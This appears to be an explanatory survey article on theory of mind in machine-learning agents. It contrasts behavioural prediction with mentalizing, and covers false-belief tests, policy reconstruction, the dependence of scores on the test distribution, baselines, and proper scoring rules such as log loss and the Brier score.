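# Behavioural and Mentalizing Theory of Mind in Machine-Learning Agents: Definitions and Their Limits

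## What it means for one agent to model another

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a poker program, or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. Most agents share their surroundings with other agents, human or artificial, and do better if they can anticipate what those agents will do. A driverless car has to predict what the van ahead will do, and a tutoring program has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood. Researchers call this agent modelling, or opponent modelling where the work grew out of games such as chess. When they borrow from psychology, they call it theory of mind.

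*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction of some property of that agent. The property may be the agent's next action, its class of behaviour ("aggressive", say), or its current goals and plans. A survey needs a definition this broad, but it includes predictions that are hard to check, because an agent's goals, unlike its actions, cannot be observed.

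### Observer, target and policy

The observer is the agent that models another agent, the target. The target's policy is the rule that gives the probability $P(a \mid H)$ of each action $a$ for each observation history $H$, where $H$ is everything the target has observed up to that moment.

A policy is deterministic if, for every history, one action has probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. Albrecht and Stone point out that a deterministic target is much easier to model, because the same history always leads to the same action and simple structures such as decision trees can capture it. But an observer that assumes determinism cannot represent targets that randomise on purpose, as a good bluffer does, or make mistakes, as people do.

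The observer also has a history, which need not match the target's. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) kept the two histories separate when they trained a neural network to watch simulated agents move around small grids and collect objects. The observer network receives the whole grid and every move, but not the target's policy or rewards. The target may see only the squares near it, so it can have less information about the grid than the observer does. A target can then act on information that the observer's view of the grid shows to be out of date.

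### Premack and Woodruff's question

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, meaning that an individual "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because it can be used to predict what others will do.

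Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that were overhead, outside the wall, behind a box, or behind a box full of cement blocks. The trainer froze each tape on its last five seconds, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her cues. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the cement-block problem. Premack and Woodruff's preferred interpretation was that she thought the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them.

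Premack and Woodruff admitted that the experiment could not establish this. Sarah had spent years solving roughly similar problems, so she might simply have chosen the photograph that completed a familiar sequence. That would explain the same 21 choices without reference to mental states. She might also have chosen what she would have done in the man's place. A further test counted against this second explanation, because the actor's identity affected her choices. She chose good outcomes for a trainer she liked on all eight trials, but for a man she did not like on only two of eight. But, as Premack and Woodruff recognised, she may have been choosing what she wanted to happen to the actor rather than predicting what the actor would do.

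Premack and Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee imputed mental states at all, and left for later the question of how accurately she did so. In the original sense of the term, then, an individual can have a theory of mind and still predict badly. This distinction bears on how machine-learning researchers later used the term.

Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the evidence on the 1978 question thirty years later. They found solid support for the view that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but no evidence at that date that they understand false beliefs.

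### The false-belief test

In Sarah's test, the man in the cage was right about where the bananas were, as far as the tapes showed. An animal that attended to his beliefs about the bananas therefore had no reason to choose differently from one that attended only to the bananas. Tests like this would distinguish the two better if the person had a false belief.

Wimmer and Perner developed a false-belief test for children in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used a simpler version that became standard. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. Most children of two or three name the object's current location. By about four, according to Leslie (1994),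 children attribute the false belief to Sally and predict her behaviour from it.

The test depends on Anne moving the marble. If it stayed in the basket, a child who knew nothing of beliefs could report where it was and be right about Sally by accident. Once Anne moves it, Sally's belief about its location is false, so a correct answer suggests that the child takes her belief, rather than the marble's actual location, to cause her action. Bloom and German (2000) give this rationale for the test, but they are wary of reading too much into failure. To pass, a child also has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both the old place and the new one. A child who can do all of this except remember both places will also fail.

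### Two senses of one phrase

An observer can model a target in two senses. In the behavioural sense, the observer can predict the target's actions by any means. In the mentalizing sense, the observer represents unobservable states of the target, such as beliefs and goals, as causes of the target's actions. Premack and Woodruff's definition is mentalizing, and the observer can use the states it imputes to make predictions. Machine-learning papers often start with that definition but end up using the behavioural one.

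Rabinowitz and colleagues do so within a single paper. They introduce theory of mind as the ability to represent the desires, beliefs and intentions of others. The main task they then set their network is to predict what a target will do next, given recordings of what it did before. One part of the network bears the name "mental state net", but its output is a list of numbers that training shaped because those numbers helped with the predictions. The name is no evidence that any of them stands for a belief. (In a later experiment they did train the network to report the target's beliefs, which comes closer to the definition they started from.)

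Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of how researchers test language models, define "literal theory of mind" as the ability to predict the behaviour of others. They write that the machine-learning literature is "generally unconcerned" about the distinction between predicting behaviour and modelling mental states. They side with the literature, saying that if an observer predicts well, it makes no practical difference whether it contains a model of anyone's mental state. But they also allow beliefs and intentions to count as abstract descriptions of behaviour, which gives some support to later writers who have made the definition sound more like mentalizing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates it as the ability to predict another agent's "mental states or behavior". *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark built on dialogues, quotes the original wording and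 then describes the older tests as tests of "latent state attribution".

*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) defines a model as a mapping from the perceived environment to a collection of "insights" about the target. An insight may be the target's intention, its emotional state or its most likely next decision, and no kind of insight has priority over the others. The definition therefore fits both the behavioural and the mentalizing senses of modelling, and does not settle the choice between them.

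*Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives a stricter definition, on which theory of mind means making sense of observable behaviour by reasoning about unobservable mental states. In its example, a person who opens a door for a colleague may have worked out what the colleague wants, or may open doors out of habit. An observer could not tell which, so the paper separates the "behavioural" level, on which the two cases look alike, from the "mechanistic" level, on which they differ.

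Research on planning also distinguishes "intentional" from "subintentional" models. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) build a model of the target around a candidate policy, a function from the target's possible observation histories to probabilities over its actions. They call a model intentional if it ascribes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the target, and subintentional if it ascribes none of these. Their simplest subintentional model gives every action the same probability.

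| Pair of terms | Who uses it | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| behaviour reading / mindreading | psychologists who study animals and children | predicting from observable cues | predicting by attributing mental states |
| literal / functional | Riemer and colleagues | predicting what the target will do | choosing actions that suit this target |
| subintentional / intentional | Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi | a model of the target without beliefs or preferences | a model that ascribes beliefs, preferences and rationality |
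| behavioural / mechanistic | van der Meulen and colleagues | what an outsider can see an agent do | the process that produced it |

The pairs do not draw the same distinction, and reading the columns as a progression from shallow to deep leads to mistakes. Functional theory of mind is in the right-hand column with mindreading, yet it requires no representation of mental states. Riemer and colleagues state that an agent may adapt to its partner without any explicit model of the partner's mind. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi sort models by their content, while van der Meulen and colleagues sort levels of description, so even a mindreader has a behavioural level. "Literal" is the most misleading of the terms, because Riemer and colleagues use it for prediction, which an observer can manage without a theory of mind in the full sense that the word suggests.

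### A robot and two boxes

A small example keeps the senses apart. A robot works in a room with two boxes. It sees an object go into one of them and then leaves the room. Sometimes a person moves the object to the other box while the robot is away, and sometimes nobody touches it. The robot returns, finds both boxes closed, and goes to one of them to fetch the object. Its policy is stochastic:

$$P(\text{box where it last saw the object} \mid H) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{other box} \mid H) = 0.1$$

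The history $H$ is the robot's own, so it does not include the move, which happened while the robot was out of the room. The move therefore leaves both probabilities unchanged. Nothing observable beforehand distinguishes the one trip in ten on which the robot goes to the other box.

Three observers stay in the room, see everything, and must each name a box before the robot chooses one. The reality observer names the box that holds the object, the tracking observer names the box where the robot last saw it, and the coin-tosser picks a box by tossing a coin.

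As long as nobody moves the object, the reality observer and the tracking observer always name the same box, so no number of such trips will tell them apart. Both are right nine times in ten. If someone moves the object, the robot is in Sally's position. The tracking observer is still right nine times in ten, but the reality observer now answers as a three-year-old would and is right one time in ten. The coin-tosser is right half the time in either case. Its guesses match the subintentional model in which every action is equally probable, so by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's definition it too can be said to have a model of the robot, though that model is useless for prediction.

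The tracking observer may be the one that mentalizes, but where the robot last saw the object is a fact about the past that a camera could have recorded. The observer may treat that fact as the source of a belief that now steers the robot. Or it may follow a behaviour rule, which links observable cues to a predicted action without reference to any mental state: the robot goes back to the box that last had the object in it while the robot was looking. Both versions predict the same box on every trip, so the rival explanation of Sarah's choices applies here too.

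It helps to ask separately whether an observer predicts the target well, whether it uses the prediction, and whether it represents the target's mental states. Any of these can hold without the others. The tracking observer with the behaviour rule predicts as well as anything could here but represents no belief. An observer that has to meet the robot at its box might correctly predict the left box and then wait at the right one. Riemer and colleagues found that some language models behaved much like this in rock-paper-scissors, predicting an opponent's unvarying choice but failing to exploit it. An observer might also attribute the wrong belief to the robot, for instance by assuming that it heard the move while in the corridor. This observer mentalizes, but it predicts worse than a coin flip whenever someone moves the object.

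## The behavioural definition: predicting actions accurately

An obvious way to make the behavioural sense exact is to count correct predictions. Take a test distribution $D$, meaning the mix of situations in the test, and draw one situation from it at random. The situation fixes what the observer has seen so far, $h$, and what the target has seen, $H$. The observer names one action, $\hat a(h)$, and the target then takes an action $a$ with the probabilities that its policy gives. On the accuracy definition, the observer models the target over $D$ to degree $t$ if

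$$\Pr\left[\hat a(h) = a\right] \ge t, \qquad (h,H)\sim D,\quad a\sim P(\cdot \mid H)$$

If nobody ever moves the object in the two-box room, the reality observer and the tracking observer both model the robot to degree 0.9, and the coin-tosser models it to degree 0.5.

This threshold form is a reconstruction from what researchers do. Cuzzolin complains that the field has worked with "partial, implicit operative definitions" of machine theory of mind, and the accuracy definition is one of them. Riemer and colleagues report that researchers studying several agents that learn together generally treat theory of mind as the ability to predict another agent's actions. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) opens by treating "predicting the behavior of others" and theory of mind as the same thing. Papers in this tradition report the percentage of actions that an observer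 predicted correctly, and readers decide whether it is high enough.

Riemer and colleagues' formal version of literal theory of mind is more general. They define a loss over $T$ steps, starting from a given state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{literal}} = d\big(\phi(a_1,\dots,a_T),\ \phi(\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T)\big)$$

The $a_i$ are the target's actions and the $\hat a_i$ are the observer's predictions. The abstraction map $\phi$ redescribes a sequence of actions, for instance as the pursuit of some goal, and the distance function $d$ measures how much the descriptions of the actual and predicted actions differ. If $\phi$ leaves the actions as they are and $d$ is the percentage of steps on which they differ, the loss is 100% minus the accuracy. Riemer and colleagues use this setting in their experiments. Because the loss has no threshold, it measures how well the observer predicts but doesn't determine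 whether the observer has a model.

They intend $\phi$ to cover beliefs and emotions as well, though they concede that actions alone may not reveal an emotional state. This limit is more serious than they allow, because $\phi$ takes only actions as input and so gives the same description to two targets that act alike but believe different things. The loss therefore still measures behavioural theory of mind, even if $\phi$ labels its output as a belief or an emotion.

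### What the definition leaves open

Anyone computing an accuracy must first choose the threshold $t$, the time horizon, the level at which to describe actions, where to read off the prediction, and $D$.

An accuracy threshold means little without the number of options. With two options, a coin toss would be right half the time. Jha and colleagues tested observers in one environment with 6 actions and another with 19. In the second, uniform guessing would be right about 5% of the time, so being right half the time would be far better than chance.

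They also scored predictions over two horizons in the smaller environment, the target's next action and a run of about ten further actions. The choice of horizon can greatly affect the score. The tracking observer, for example, predicts any one trip correctly with probability 0.9, but ten trips in a row with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. A longer horizon need not be harder, though, if the description is coarse enough. *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind* (Chen, Vondrick and Lipson, 2021) gives the example of a colleague who gets up with an empty cup and heads for the coffee machine. It is easy to predict that the colleague will soon be back at the desk with a full cup, even though each movement along the way is unpredictable.

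Some researchers describe behaviour in mental terms. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to output the probability that each intention on a fixed list is active. In the cooking game Overcooked, one such intention is to pick up an onion from the onion pile. The game environment supplies the correct labels, so an experimenter can mark predictions of intentions right or wrong, as with predictions of raw actions.

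How an experimenter obtains a model's prediction can greatly change its measured accuracy. Riemer and colleagues had the language model Mixtral predict an opponent that played the same move in all 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. When they took the prediction directly from the model's next-word probabilities, it was right 96.7% of the time. When they posed the same problem as a question and waited for an answer in the right format, accuracy fell to 59.6%. When they had the model write out its reasoning first, accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as guessing at random among three moves. Accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the method used to get answers from it, and anyone claiming that a system models a target should name both.

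### Does an explicit model add anything?

Despite these unresolved questions, researchers can test whether an observer meets the behavioural definition by recording what the target does, without access to the target's beliefs. Cuzzolin doubts that observers could be trained on true mental states, because in realistic settings that information is unavailable and may not even exist, whereas they can learn from the difference between predicted and observed behaviour. Researchers can also apply the definition to a chimpanzee, a lookup table or a language model without first settling how any of them works.

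Riemer and colleagues argue that the definition of theory of mind should describe the problem an observer solves and leave the method open. Their argument draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A model-based method learns how the environment responds to actions and uses that knowledge to plan, while a model-free method learns directly which actions lead to rewards. Riemer and colleagues compare an explicit model of another agent to the model of the environment. They argue that it would make sense to include such a model in the definition only if model-based methods could express some behaviour that model-free methods could not. In reinforcement learning, they say, both kinds of method can express the same behaviours.

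If a planner always takes the same action after a given history, a large enough table can list that action next to that history. But a learner would not necessarily find that table from the available data, and observers usually have to predict targets they have watched only briefly.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that a model-free learner can need exponentially more practice runs than a model-based one. They constructed a family of decision problems, each $H$ steps long, with at most one unit of reward to win. A model-based learner finds a nearly optimal policy after a number of runs that grows only polynomially with $H$. A model-free learner needs on the order of $2^H$ runs, which is about a billion for 30 steps. With far fewer runs, it has at least a one-in-three chance, on some problem in the family, of ending up more than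 half a unit short of the optimum. Both learners start with a set of candidates that includes the right answer, so the gap isn't due to a limit on what either can express.

Sun and colleagues describe two limits of the theorem. The model-based learner's candidate models must include the true dynamics of the environment, which can be a much stronger assumption than having the right policy among the candidates. The model-free learner in the proof receives information about each situation only through the values that its candidate functions assign to it, and a richer set of functions can remove the gap between the two learners.

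Expressible functions can also differ in how large a representation they need. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes problems in which very shallow logic circuits can compute how the environment behaves, while computing the optimal policy is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient general method. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a broad class of problems in which the environment is simpler to represent than the value function, which gives the expected reward from each situation. The paper offers this as one reason model-based methods usually need less data.

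So equal expressiveness does not imply equal generalization, and an explicit model may still add something despite Riemer and colleagues' argument. But these theorems are about models of an environment, so we cannot yet conclude that it adds a representation of beliefs and goals. A target's beliefs may be a compact description from which its many actions follow, but another description may be just as compact.

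Jha and colleagues' own system is a case in point. It is called ROTE, and it predicts a target by writing short computer programs that would have produced the behaviour so far. A language model proposes the programs. ROTE then weights each program $\lambda$ by how well it fits the observed actions:

$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\lambda) \prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

Here $o_i$ is the observation that came with action $a_i$. Each program picks one action at each step. ROTE gives that action probability $1-\epsilon$ and splits the small remainder $\epsilon$ among the others, so one unexpected action does not rule a program out. The programs may track internal states, such as which leg of a patrol the target is on, but they don't have to include beliefs or desires.

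In one experiment, ROTE was given 20 steps of a simulated agent's behaviour and then, without further learning, predicted the agent's next ten actions in a new layout. It was less accurate than in the original layout, but more accurate than each of the other methods. These included behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate actions, and a version of inverse planning, which infers which beliefs and goals would make a planner act as the target did. The targets in this experiment were following scripts such as "patrol counterclockwise", which suits a method that looks for programs. Jha and colleagues also collected behaviour from people, but asked them to act out the same ten scripts. ROTE was also more accurate than the other methods in a household simulator, where the targets were language-model agents doing chores. But there, forcing its programs into a strict script format made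 them markedly worse, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

A defender of the accuracy definition can accept all of this. If an internal model helps an observer generalize, the observer will predict more accurately in unfamiliar situations after little observation. The defender then has to include unfamiliar situations in $D$ and specify how much of the target's past behaviour the observer sees.

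### Reconstructing a policy from past actions

Researchers have many methods for predicting an agent's actions from its past behaviour. Albrecht and Stone group the most direct ones as policy reconstruction, in which the observer fits a model of the target's decision rule to the actions it has seen. The oldest example, from 1951, is fictitious play, in which the observer counts how often the target has taken each action and uses the frequencies as probabilities.

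An observer that knows only how often the robot goes to each box does badly in the two-box room. If people put the object in the left and right boxes equally often, the robot goes left about half the time, and the observer is right about half the time. The observer reaches 90% if it keeps separate counts for separate circumstances, one set for trips on which the robot last saw the object on the left and another for trips on which it last saw the object on the right. It is then the same as the tracking observer, although all it does is count.

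It is hard to know which circumstances need separate counts. Albrecht and Stone explain that predictions are unreliable when they use too little of the history, or the wrong part of it, and that learning is slow when they use too much. If an observer keeps counts for every combination of the last $n$ observations, and each can take $m$ values, it needs up to $m^n$ sets of counts. Five observations with ten values each make 100,000 sets, most of which will stay empty for a long time. Some methods therefore try many subsets of the recent history and use the one that gives the most certain prediction.

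Counting also gives no prediction for a situation that has never come up. Case-based methods predict from similar situations instead. In robot soccer, for example, an observer can find the earlier cases in which the ball and the players were in the most similar positions, and predict that the target will do what it did then. But someone has to choose the measure of similarity or find a way to learn it. Other methods look for a compact model that reproduces the behaviour. One builds a finite automaton, a device with a limited number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. The method revises the automaton whenever it mispredicts the target, looking for the smallest one that fits all the behaviour observed so far.

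None of these methods represents what the target wants, and Albrecht and Stone note that this can make it hard to generalize from observed actions. In the remedy their survey describes, the observer assumes that the target maximizes a utility function, a numerical measure of its preferences, and estimates that function from the target's actions. The observer can then predict what the target will do in a new situation by working out which action would best serve those preferences. This is a step towards mentalizing, but its only purpose is to improve predictions. It also depends on the target being rational, which the counting methods do not require.

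### A robot seen from above

Chen and colleagues tested how well an observer could predict a robot's actions from camera images alone. They programmed a small robot with four behaviours. In the first three, it drove to a green circle that served as food, either straight, with one bend, or in a zigzag. In the fourth, it drove straight to the food if it had a clear line of sight and otherwise stayed where it was. An overhead camera recorded each run as a single small image that showed the robot's path as a dark smear.

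The observer was a neural network that received an image of the first half of a run, or only the opening frame for the fourth behaviour. It had to produce an image of the finished run, with the path drawn in and the eaten food gone. It received no information about which behaviour the robot was following or about the importance of the green circles. Image-processing software marked a prediction as correct if it put the robot within one robot diameter of its real position. On images not used in training, the network was right 98.5% of the time across the four behaviours. Chen and colleagues excluded from this figure the 6.65% of cases that the software could not reliably interpret.

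A second experiment tested whether the observer could take the robot's point of view into account. The scene now contained two pieces of food and an obstacle, and the robot went to the nearest food it could see. Chen and colleagues first trained the observer only on runs in which the nearest food was visible to the robot. It scored 97.3% on new runs of that kind but 56.82% on runs in which the obstacle hid the nearest food. After training on an equal mix of the two, it scored 98.21% on the visible runs and 100% on the hidden ones.

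Chen and colleagues call this a false-belief test, although the robot is ignorant of the hidden food rather than mistaken about where it is. They interpret the improvement as a sign that the network had learned to take the robot's perspective, but admit that no such experiment can prove this. The rule "go to the nearest food with no obstacle in between" would also explain the improvement, since both the food and the obstacle are visible in the image. The score of 56.82% is also hard to explain, because an observer that always predicted that the robot would go to the nearest food should have failed on nearly all the hidden cases. The network had apparently learned something less simple, which cannot be identified from the percentage alone.

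### How the test distribution decides the score

Chen and colleagues' first network got 97.3% or 56.82% depending on the cases they tested it on, with nothing in the network changed. The two-box room shows the same effect in a form simple enough to calculate. Suppose that someone moves the object, unseen by the robot, on a fraction $q$ of the trips. Averaged over both kinds of trip, the reality observer's accuracy is

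$$0.9(1-q) + 0.1q = 0.9 - 0.8q$$

The tracking observer's accuracy does not depend on $q$.

| Trips with an unseen move | Reality observer | Tracking observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 100% | 10% | 90% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the reality observer models the robot if moves happen on 10% of trips but not if they happen on 15%, though the only difference is how often people move things.

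An engineer can sensibly choose a $D$ that matches the situations the observer will meet in use. If moves are rare, the reality observer is nearly as useful as the tracking observer. But the two observers differ only on the rare trips with a move. Cuzzolin hopes that theory of mind will help machines with such "long tail" situations, which come up too seldom to learn from directly, and accuracy over everyday situations gives them very little weight. Psychologists who use the Sally-Anne test instead build a $D$ in which the marble always moves. This separates the observers sharply, but the score doesn't show how often either would be right in daily life.

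A researcher also can't assume that a test result from one distribution carries over to another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies what an outsider can infer about an agent that always chooses the best action according to its internal model of the world. The paper assumes that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the outsider observes the agent. Even so, the agent's behaviour there may not determine what it will do if the environment changes.

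In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. The system could have either of two internal models, A and B, which agree on every result that anyone could observe. Suppose the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under model A, treatment 1 succeeds in 20% of cases and treatment 2 in 80%. Under model B, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of cases and treatment 2 in 40%. The system's choice depends on which model it has, and no amount of data from the original patients could reveal that. An observer can sometimes rule out certain decisions, and Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition under which this is possible. Accuracy over one $D$ is therefore evidence about that $D$, and any wider claim needs an assumption about how the target works.

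### Falling stones and other easy targets

Suppose that the robot always goes left, wherever the object is. An observer that always answers "left", without looking at anything, is right 100% of the time for every $D$ and meets every threshold. The same problem arises with a falling stone. Anyone who knows how fast things fall can predict where a dropped stone will be a second later, and if falling counts as an action, the stone has a deterministic policy with a single action. On the accuracy definition, the person has an excellent model of the stone, but nobody would call this theory of mind.

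One could restrict the definition to targets that are agents. If there is an independent test of what counts as an agent, this excludes the stone, but not the robot that always goes left. One possible test, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether it helps to treat the thing as having beliefs and goals, but that would bring mental states back into a definition meant to do without them. One could instead accept that people model stones, in the sense in which forecasters model the weather. That is consistent, but it makes "theory of mind" mean no more than prediction.

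A better reply is to compare the observer with a baseline, a simple predictor that lacks the ability in question. Riemer and colleagues did this in a rock-paper-scissors experiment where the opponent never changed its move. A program that did little more than count past moves predicted 97.4% of them, while the best language model in the comparison predicted 96.8%. The counting program's score shows that the task did not require understanding the opponent, so the language model's score is not strong evidence that it had such understanding.

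Jha and colleagues similarly worried that ROTE might have scored well just because its targets repeated themselves. They checked whether its accuracy rose with repetition, and found a correlation of 0.064 for repeated actions and 0.303 for revisited states. They call both "extremely low". That is true of 0.064, but 0.303 is high enough that repetition may explain some of ROTE's accuracy.

The comparison with a baseline can go into the score itself:

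$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{1 - \text{baseline accuracy}}$$

An observer no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that is always right scores 1. For the robot that always goes left, a baseline that repeats the most common action is always right, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. An undefined score is reasonable here, because a test with this target cannot distinguish a good observer from a trivial one.

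Even with a baseline, the score can still depend on $D$, and it also depends on which baseline is chosen. The tracking observer's skill is 0.8 against the coin-tosser, however often people move the object. Against the reality observer, it is about 0.44 if people move the object on 10% of trips and 0.8 if they move it on 50%. The reality observer is the right baseline for testing whether an observer takes account of what the robot has seen, because it is the best simple predictor that ignores this. Almost any observer would look good against the coin-tosser. The tracking observer cannot reach a skill of 1 against either baseline, because the robot's one trip in ten to the other box is random.

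## Why accuracy fails for random behaviour, and which scores do better

Every random target puts a ceiling on accuracy, as the robot in the two-box room does at 90%. Write $P(a \mid h)$ for the probability that the target takes action $a$ when the observer has seen $h$. An observer that names $\hat a$ is right with probability $P(\hat a \mid h)$, so it does best by naming the likeliest action. Over a test distribution $D$, the highest accuracy that any observer can expect is

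$$\text{ceiling} = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim D}\left[\max_a P(a\mid h)\right]$$

Randomising its answers can't raise the observer's expected accuracy above the probability of the most likely action. Its expected accuracy would be an average of the probabilities of the actions it names, weighted by how often it names each one, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, no observer can expect to predict more than a third of its moves correctly. An observer that knows this policy exactly reaches that accuracy, but so does one that knows nothing and guesses "rock" every round. An accuracy threshold therefore cannot show which observers have modelled the opponent, because every observer is expected to pass if the threshold is one third or lower, and none is if it is higher.

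### A perfect copy that scores badly

Take a target that goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, independently each time. An observer that always says "left" reaches the ceiling of 70%. Now build an exact copy of the target, with the same policy but its own random numbers, and use whatever the copy does as the prediction. The prediction is right if both go left or both go right:

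$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

The copy matches the target's policy exactly, yet it scores 12 percentage points lower than a rule that always predicts left. A model that gives left a probability of 99% is badly wrong about the target, but it also scores 70% if it always predicts the action it gives the higher probability, and 69.6% if it samples its predictions as the copy does.

This is a problem for the percent-error version of Riemer and colleagues' literal loss whenever the predictions are sampled actions. Over 100 steps, the perfect copy differs from the target on about 42 and the constant guess on about 30. Their general formula can avoid this problem if the abstraction map turns each sequence into its totals of lefts and rights. The copy's totals are then close to the target's, while the constant guess's are off by about 30. But totals ignore when each action happened, so an observer that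 predicted the right number of lefts in all the wrong situations would have zero loss.

### Scoring the probabilities

A better remedy is to ask the observer for a probability $q(a)$ for every action, and to score those probabilities against what the target then does. Two scores are standard, and for both of them lower is better. If the target takes action $a$, the logarithmic score, or log loss, is

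$$-\log_2 q(a)$$

and the Brier score, which came out of weather forecasting, is

$$\sum_b \big(q(b) - \mathbb{1}[b = a]\big)^2$$

where $\mathbb{1}[b=a]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. An experimenter needs only the forecasts and the actions to compute either one, and doesn't have to know the target's true policy.

Here is how three forecasts do, on average, against the 70/30 target:

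| Forecast (left/right) | Accuracy, naming the likelier action | Accuracy, sampling an answer | Brier score | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 (true) | 70% | 58% | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 99/1 | 70% | 69.6% | 0.59 | 2.00 |
| 50/50 | 50% (tie broken by a coin) | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The true forecast is best on both of the last two columns, and this is no accident of the numbers. Write $p$ for the target's true probabilities. The average log loss splits into two parts:

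$$-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 q(a) = \underbrace{-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)}_{\text{entropy of the target}} + \underbrace{\sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}}_{\text{Kullback–Leibler divergence}}$$

The entropy measures how random the target is and does not depend on the forecast. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the forecast is from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $q$ and $p$ are equal for every action. For the 70/30 target the entropy is 0.88 bits. The true model adds nothing to that, the 50/50 forecast adds about 0.12 bits, and the 99/1 model adds about 1.12 bits, so the 99/1 model scores worse than the 50/50 forecast. The average Brier score splits in the same way into $\sum_a p(a)(1-p(a))$, which depends only on the target, and $\sum_a (q(a)-p(a))^2$, which is zero only for the true forecast.

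A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities scores better on average than reporting anything else. Accuracy is proper, but not strictly proper, when the observer names the action it thinks likelier. No forecast beats the true probabilities, but forecasts of 51/49 and 99/1 score the same because only the order of the probabilities matters. Accuracy isn't proper when the observer samples its answer from its forecast. The average score is then $\sum_a p(a)q(a)$, which the observer can always raise by moving its whole forecast onto the likeliest action.

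The two observers of the rock-paper-scissors player also get different log losses. The one that knows the policy loses 1.58 bits a round, all of it from the entropy of the policy. The other, which gives rock 98% and paper and scissors 1% each, loses about 4.4 bits a round on average.

The two proper scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If an observer gives an action zero probability and the target takes it, the log loss is infinite, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 2. With log loss, a single confident mistake can therefore outweigh a long record of good forecasts, which is one reason for an observer to give even unlikely actions a little probability.

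Both scores still depend on the test distribution. If the reality observer and the tracking observer each assign 90% probability to the box they name, both have a divergence of zero as long as nobody moves the object. On a trip with an unseen move, the reality observer's divergence is about 2.5 bits. If such moves happen on a tenth of trips, its average divergence is only 0.25 bits.

### How much was there to predict?

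A log loss of 0.9 bits is nearly perfect for the 70/30 target but terrible for a target that always goes left. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing the irreducible error, the error that even a perfect model would make. Researchers often call the corresponding best score a noise ceiling. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from outside psychology. Predicting whether a stock will rise with 55% accuracy would be a striking success from past returns alone. The same accuracy would be dismal for predicting the movement of the Earth from the positions and masses of the sun and planets.

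Their proposal, which they published in 2022 as *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, is to report a model's "completeness":

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive rule} - \text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the naive rule} - \text{irreducible error}}$$

This resembles the skill score against a baseline, but uses the best achievable score instead of a perfect one. The tracking observer's skill of 0.8 against the coin-tosser becomes a completeness of 1, because no observer could do better.

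One of their tests is close to opponent modelling. They used the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model to predict 23,137 choices that people made when they first played one of 486 games, each with three actions per player. In that model, some players choose at random, others respond to random play, and more sophisticated players respond to a mix of the less sophisticated. For each game, the prediction was the action with the highest probability under the model.

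| Set of games | Error of random guessing | Error of the model | Best achievable error (estimated) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no action clearly worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| a much larger joint payoff lies off the model's path | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 67% |
| one action far better against random play | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

The model captured about the same share of the predictable part of people's behaviour in the middle set as in the top one. Its error was lower in the middle set, but people were also more predictable there.

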